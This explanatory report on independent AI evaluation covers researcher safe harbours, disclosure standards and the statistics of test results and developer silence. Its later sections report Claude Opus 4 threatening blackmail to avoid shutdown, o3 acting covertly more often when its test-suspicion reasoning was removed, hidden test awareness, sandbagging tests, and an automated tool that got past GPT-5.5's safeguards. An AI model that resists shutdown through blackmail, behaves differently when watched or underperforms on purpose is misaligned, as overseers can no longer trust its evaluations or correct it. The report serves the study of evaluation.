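Some companies already had safe harbours for researchers, but most covered only traditional security flaws, such as access to someone else's account, and left out problems like hate speech or dangerous advice. Anthropic and Meta also kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

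Longpre and colleagues proposed two broader commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and would waive the terms of service that prohibit their work. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would let them appeal any suspension. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, to keep the company from favouring friendly ones.

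In return, researchers would have to test only permitted systems, protect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company's promise can protect them only from its own civil claims, so they could still face prosecution, for instance if they got a model to generate illegal images.

### What companies have adopted since 2024

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors, extended the proposal. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, says the paper calls for new standards for protecting researchers and reporting flaws, and for infrastructure to coordinate disclosure. Coordination could be especially useful for AI agents, because many of them run on a few models. Someone who finds a flaw in one product may have found one that affects dozens, and without coordination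 would have to contact each company separately.

Companies have adopted parts of these ideas. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, although Longpre and colleagues found its scope somewhat unclear. In January 2026, the bug bounty company HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), companies that adopt it agree not to take legal action over good-faith research, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers against claims by third parties.

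HackerOne's version of the safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If HubSpot adopted it, a researcher testing HubSpot's Breeze might still have to worry about OpenAI's terms, because Breeze runs on OpenAI's models. The safe harbour is also optional for HackerOne's customers.

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their security research programmes. OpenAI, for example, chooses outside testers through an application process. This gives approved researchers more certainty but does little for those the company turns down.

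Governments have encouraged companies to go further. In July 2026, five cybersecurity bodies from the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Japan published joint guidance on working with security researchers. It includes safe-harbour language, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). But the guidance concerns security research in general, so it may not help someone who studies whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

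### What evaluators should share

Canada's AI safety institute has set out what it thinks evaluators should disclose. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the government department that houses the institute, recommends as much transparency as possible by default. At a minimum, it wants evaluators to report:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it is meant to inform
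- what they measured, and how
- the version and settings of the model or system
- the uncertainty and limits of the results
- any conflicts of interest

The institute illustrates uncertainty with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87% may be no better. Evaluators should also disclose when they used an AI model to judge the answers and how many of its judgements people checked. METR disclosed both when it explained how it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' transcripts.

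The guidance gives three reasons evaluators may withhold details, which are that the details contain dangerous information, would teach people how to attack a model, or would spoil the test if published. Even then, evaluators should describe how they built the test and, where possible, provide invented examples. The guidance does not list trade secrets as a reason, and it does not explain what evaluators should do when a contract prevents them from following it, as OpenAI's contracts could.

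Its most useful suggestion for the seven cases is to prepare a different version of the report for each of three audiences. Developers would get the full findings so they could fix problems. Trusted bodies, such as governments and independent overseers, would get sensitive details under controls. The public would get enough to understand the result but not enough to misuse it. METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic had a full version for the company and a reduced one for the public. No version for a trusted body was announced, though such a body could have checked the evidence that Anthropic removed.

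## How far a test result, or silence, should change a risk estimate

Even when an evaluator publishes a report, readers may see only part of the evidence, and for many products they see none. Insurers and customers still have to estimate the risk. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how far a test result should change their estimate. They can also apply it when they have no result, but that takes more assumptions.

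### What a clean result is worth

The numbers in this hypothetical example are invented. Before any test, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system has a serious flaw. An outside test finds the flaw 60% of the time when it is there, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time when it isn't.

If 1,000 developers each had such a system, 200 systems would have the flaw and 800 would not. Testing all of them would give these results:

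| | With the flaw | Without it | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse result | 120 | 40 | 120 / 160 = 75% |
| Clean result | 80 | 760 | 80 / 840 = 9.5% |

Bayes' rule gives the same answer for a clean result directly:

P(flaw | clean) = (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095

So a clean result roughly halves the reader's estimate. A test that found 95% of flaws would miss only 10 of the 200 flawed systems, and a clean result would then lower the estimate to about 1.3%.

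How far a result should change a risk estimate also depends on the reader's initial estimate. With the original test, a clean result lowers an estimate of 50% to 30%, and an estimate of 5% to about 2%. Evaluators can't settle which initial estimate is right, but if they estimate how often their test misses flaws and raises false alarms, each reader can calculate their own revised estimate.

False alarms weaken both adverse and clean results. If the test wrongly flagged 30% of models without the flaw, an adverse result would mean only a 33% chance of a flaw, and a clean result would mean a 12.5% chance. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a UK AISI report from July 2025 that criticised many tests for scheming because they lacked control conditions and relied on anecdotes. In one well-known test, Anthropic's researchers let models read a fictional user's emails, which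 revealed an affair and a plan to shut the model down, and Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail. The researchers had deliberately closed off the model's other options, and all the models they tested tried to avoid the shutdown in some way. If every model fails a test, a failure doesn't help distinguish models with the flaw from those without it, so the estimate should stay at 20%. Researchers who design such tests reply that the tests show what a model can do under specific circumstances, which is a fair defence but supports a narrower claim than the one in most of the headlines.

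### When the developer picks the result

Suppose a developer commissions three independent tests and publishes one clean result. A reader who doesn't know about the other two will lower the estimate to 9.5%. But the developer could have published a clean result unless all three tests came out adverse, which happens only 22% of the time (0.6³) even when the system has the flaw. The published result therefore shows only that at least one test was clean:

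P(flaw | at least one clean) = (0.20 × 0.784) / (0.20 × 0.784 + 0.80 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.16

The estimate falls from 20% to about 16%, although the test itself was just as good as before. That figure is an average over very different situations:

| Clean results out of three | How often this happens | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 17% | 35% |
| 1 | 9% | 94% |
| 0 | 4% | 99.8% |

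A developer with three clean results would do far better to publish them all, because the risk estimate would fall to 1.8% if the tests are independent. But three evaluators who use the same method may all miss the same flaw, and their results would then be only slightly stronger evidence than a single result.

Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, blame public leaderboards for encouraging this sort of cherry-picking. They mention Devin, a coding agent that did impressively on a software benchmark but performed unevenly on real work. A developer can also cherry-pick from a single test by choosing how to score it. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol (11.3, 71 and over 270 hours) came from one evaluation.

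### Why silence might be bad news

Grossman's 1981 economics paper, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, examines what buyers should conclude from a seller's silence. It describes a seller with a closed box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may stay silent but may not lie.

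If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have promised "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. Because buyers assume the worst that fits the seller's statement, any seller with apples does best to disclose the exact number. Economists call this "unravelling".

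Milgrom reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) for a salesman who has several pieces of information about a product and can hide any of them but can't falsify them. Buyers treat whatever he withholds as unfavourable, so he discloses everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the information. The salesman then reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. The 16% calculation follows this reasoning. If the one published result is clean, the buyer can infer only that the other two are no better than clean, which doesn't rule out any result.

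Both models make the strong assumptions that disclosure is free and easy to verify, and that buyers know the seller has the information. In Milgrom's model, buyers can also check a seller's claim to have reported everything. Milgrom suggested dropping this assumption by making the amount of information uncertain, but did not pursue the idea.

### Why it often isn't

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the company's future earnings. One of his explanations is that investors may not know whether the managers have any information. When a company is silent, investors can't tell whether it knows nothing or is withholding bad news, so they can't assume the worst. This makes it easier for companies to withhold bad news. Companies then disclose some of their information and withhold the rest, which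 *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) also found.

AI developers are often in this position. In the example, suppose that half of the 1,000 developers commission a test, whether or not their system has the flaw. They publish 80% of clean results and 30% of adverse ones. (Developers do sometimes publish bad news, as OpenAI did in its system card for GPT-6 Astra.) This leaves 640 developers who publish nothing:

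- 500 never commissioned a test.
- 84 have a clean result they didn't publish.
- 56 have an adverse result they didn't publish.

Of these 640 systems, 150 have the flaw, so silence raises the estimate only from 20% to about 23%. If all 1,000 developers commissioned a test, 280 would stay silent and 100 of those would have a flawed system, so silence would raise the estimate to about 36%.

Silence is worse news when developers are more selective. The last column below shows what happens if they publish every clean result and no adverse ones:

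| Developers who commission a test | Chance of a flaw given silence, 80% of clean and 30% of adverse results published | Chance of a flaw given silence, only clean results published |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.5% | 21% |
| 50% | 23% | 28% |
| 90% | 31% | 52% |
| 100% | 36% | 75% |

The bottom right figure is Grossman's case, because everyone knows that a result exists and only developers with bad news stay silent. When half of the developers are untested, silence raises the estimate to only 28%, even if every bad result is concealed, so silence becomes informative only once testing is nearly standard practice.

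Nobody knows how many of the 23 agents in the AI Agent Index with no outside testing on record have been tested privately, so a customer should not treat silence about any one of them as strong evidence of a flaw. The customer has mainly lost the test result, which could have lowered the risk estimate to 9.5% or raised it to 75%. With the estimate at 23%, the customer has to treat a developer hiding an adverse result much like one whose system is fine.

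The calculation assumes that flawed systems are as likely to be tested as sound ones. If developers who suspect a problem avoid testing, silence is somewhat stronger evidence of a flaw. For example, if 40% of developers with the flaw commissioned a test, compared with 60% of those without it, silence would raise the estimate to 27% under the 80% and 30% publication rates.

There are also innocent reasons to keep quiet about a good result. Disclosure may reveal trade secrets. Sellers may also not know what their audience wants, which is the subject of *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018). For example, a finding that a model is very good at hacking might attract security companies but alarm regulators. *Silence is Safest* also cites research in which restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not display them, while those with fairly good ratings did, to stand out from worse ones. A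 developer with an excellent reputation might likewise see little need to publish an outside test.

### Access without a result

After the recent announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI, it is easy to mistake an evaluator's access to a company for a finding about its models. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) makes this distinction in its title. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) similarly questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

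In Bayes' rule, better access raises the probability that a test will find a flaw if one exists. Raising it from 60% to 95% makes a clean result much more reassuring. Until there is a result, access is evidence only if developers with sound systems and developers with flawed ones grant it at different rates. If 60% of developers with a sound system invite evaluators and 40% of those with a flawed one do, the invitation alone lowers the estimated probability of a flaw from 20% to about 14%. That is a smaller drop than a clean result from even a mediocre test would produce, and it disappears if companies invite evaluators mainly for publicity.

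Announcing a test also makes later silence stronger evidence of risk. Readers know that Apollo is assessing OpenAI's models, so they couldn't put a missing report down to there having been no test. In the example, silence raises the estimate to 36% or more when readers know about the test, instead of 23%. A report may be late for harmless reasons, but a developer that announces an evaluation loses most of the benefit of the doubt that Dye describes.

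### No failures in 300 runs

In the example so far, a system either has a flaw or doesn't. Many dangers depend instead on how often an AI system does something harmful, and a test can easily miss a rare failure.

If a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. This is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *The First Positive*, a paper on medical testing, notes that for more than 30 runs the rule agrees with the exact limit to the nearest percentage point.

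If a system has no failures in 300 runs, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. To exclude a rate of one in a million, a tester would need about three million runs without a failure. The tests of hacking ability described earlier often had only 10 attempts, and a model that fails all 10 could still have a true success rate of 26%.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* makes the same point to surgeons who report a series of operations without a death. A complication that has not happened yet can still happen, and the number of operations without it shows how common it might be.

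The 1% is an upper limit, though, and using it as the best estimate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a buyer must choose between this system and a rival known to fail in 0.8% of uses. A buyer who treats 1% as this system's failure rate will choose the rival. But if every failure rate seemed equally likely before the test, the expected rate after 300 runs without a failure is only about 0.33%, so this system is probably the better choice.

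Even that figure depends on the starting assumption. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.17%, or about 1,700 failures in a million uses instead of 3,300. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that these supposedly neutral assumptions can lead to conflicting recommendations. It recommends using what is already known, such as how often similar systems fail, and accounting for the full uncertainty when making the decision.

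### When evaluators don't try hard enough

The 60% in the example reflects everything that helps a test find a flaw, including the evaluator's effort. If weak elicitation halved it to 30%, a clean result would lower the estimate only to about 16%. One clean result hand-picked from three would lower the estimate by roughly the same amount, but with weak elicitation this happens even though the developer has hidden nothing.

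Recent tests show how much the set-up can matter. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated network attacks when the software around it used "compaction", which condenses earlier work so that the model doesn't lose track during long tasks. An evaluator without this feature would have underestimated the model. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts used Codex to build a tool that kept trying the same trick to get past them, even after an attempt had been blocked. The experts got harmful hacking content in response to every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. Testers who had only typed prompts by hand might have reported that the safeguards worked.

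OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to describe a score as a lower limit if performance was still improving when they stopped. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate can still be dangerous. A successful attack on AISI's hardest range with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $168. If each run cost that much and a model succeeded 1% of the time, an attacker would pay about $16,800 per success, which many criminal groups could afford. Even 300 failed attempts in a row would barely rule out a 1% success rate at 95% confidence.

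### When the model recognises the test

More testing effort may not help if a model behaves well because it has noticed the test. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can already distinguish tests from real use with high reliability, and that some of them reason about how to respond strategically.

The best evidence that suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that edit the model's reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes one that Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3. Removing reasoning in which o3 suspected a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when the researchers inserted such reasoning.

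A difference of this size matters in a short test. Suppose a flawed model acts covertly in 24.2% of real tasks and an evaluator runs 10 independent trials. If the model behaves the same way in the test, the evaluator has a 6% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If suspicion lowers the rate to 13.2%, that chance rises to 24%. A clean result would then leave a 6% chance of a flaw instead of 1.6%, given the 20% starting estimate and the 5% false alarm rate.

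Evaluators can check a model's chain of thought for signs that it suspects a test, but they will miss some. Anthropic found signs of unspoken test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in 0.8%. A newer method found such signs 16% of the time where the model had never mentioned being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

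Apollo concludes that evaluators should always assume a model may know it is being tested, and that they need white-box access to correct for this awareness. Apollo would benefit from that access, but its argument is sound for tests of deception, where good behaviour is the most doubtful result. Test awareness matters less when a model succeeds at something dangerous, such as a network attack.

The design of a test can also reveal that it is a test. GPT-5.5 often showed suspicion in Apollo's sandbagging test but never in the comparison samples. The incentive to underperform may itself have prompted the suspicion, and it is hard to test for sandbagging without such an incentive.

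### When the product changes after the test

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested. This also applies to later versions of a product. In 2024, eKathimerini's *AI has a measurement problem* criticized companies for updating their models so often, and with so few detailed release notes, that a chatbot might fail at a task one day and excel at it the next.

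AISI's tests of Mythos Preview are a more recent example. No model had solved the Cooling Tower range by April 2026, but a newer version of Mythos Preview solved it in May, so within weeks anyone relying on the April result would have underestimated the newer version. The compaction example shows that a product can also become more capable when the developer changes only the software around the model.

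A simple calculation shows how quickly a clean result can lose its value. Suppose each update has a 5% chance of introducing a serious flaw into a sound system, and never removes one:

| | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% |
| After a clean result | 9.5% |
| After one update | 14% |
| After two updates | 18% |
| After three updates | 22% |

After three updates, the reader's risk estimate should be slightly higher than before the test. With the better test, which finds 95% of flaws, the estimate would rise from 1.3% to about 15% after the same three updates. Most of that risk would come from the updates, so a quick new test could be more useful than a more thorough original one.

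For similar reasons, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue for ongoing evaluation instead of occasional tests. Developers could also help by saying what each update changed. A reader told that an update only changed a button's colour could leave the estimate at 9.5%, but one told that the product could now send emails by itself would have good reason to disregard most of the old result.
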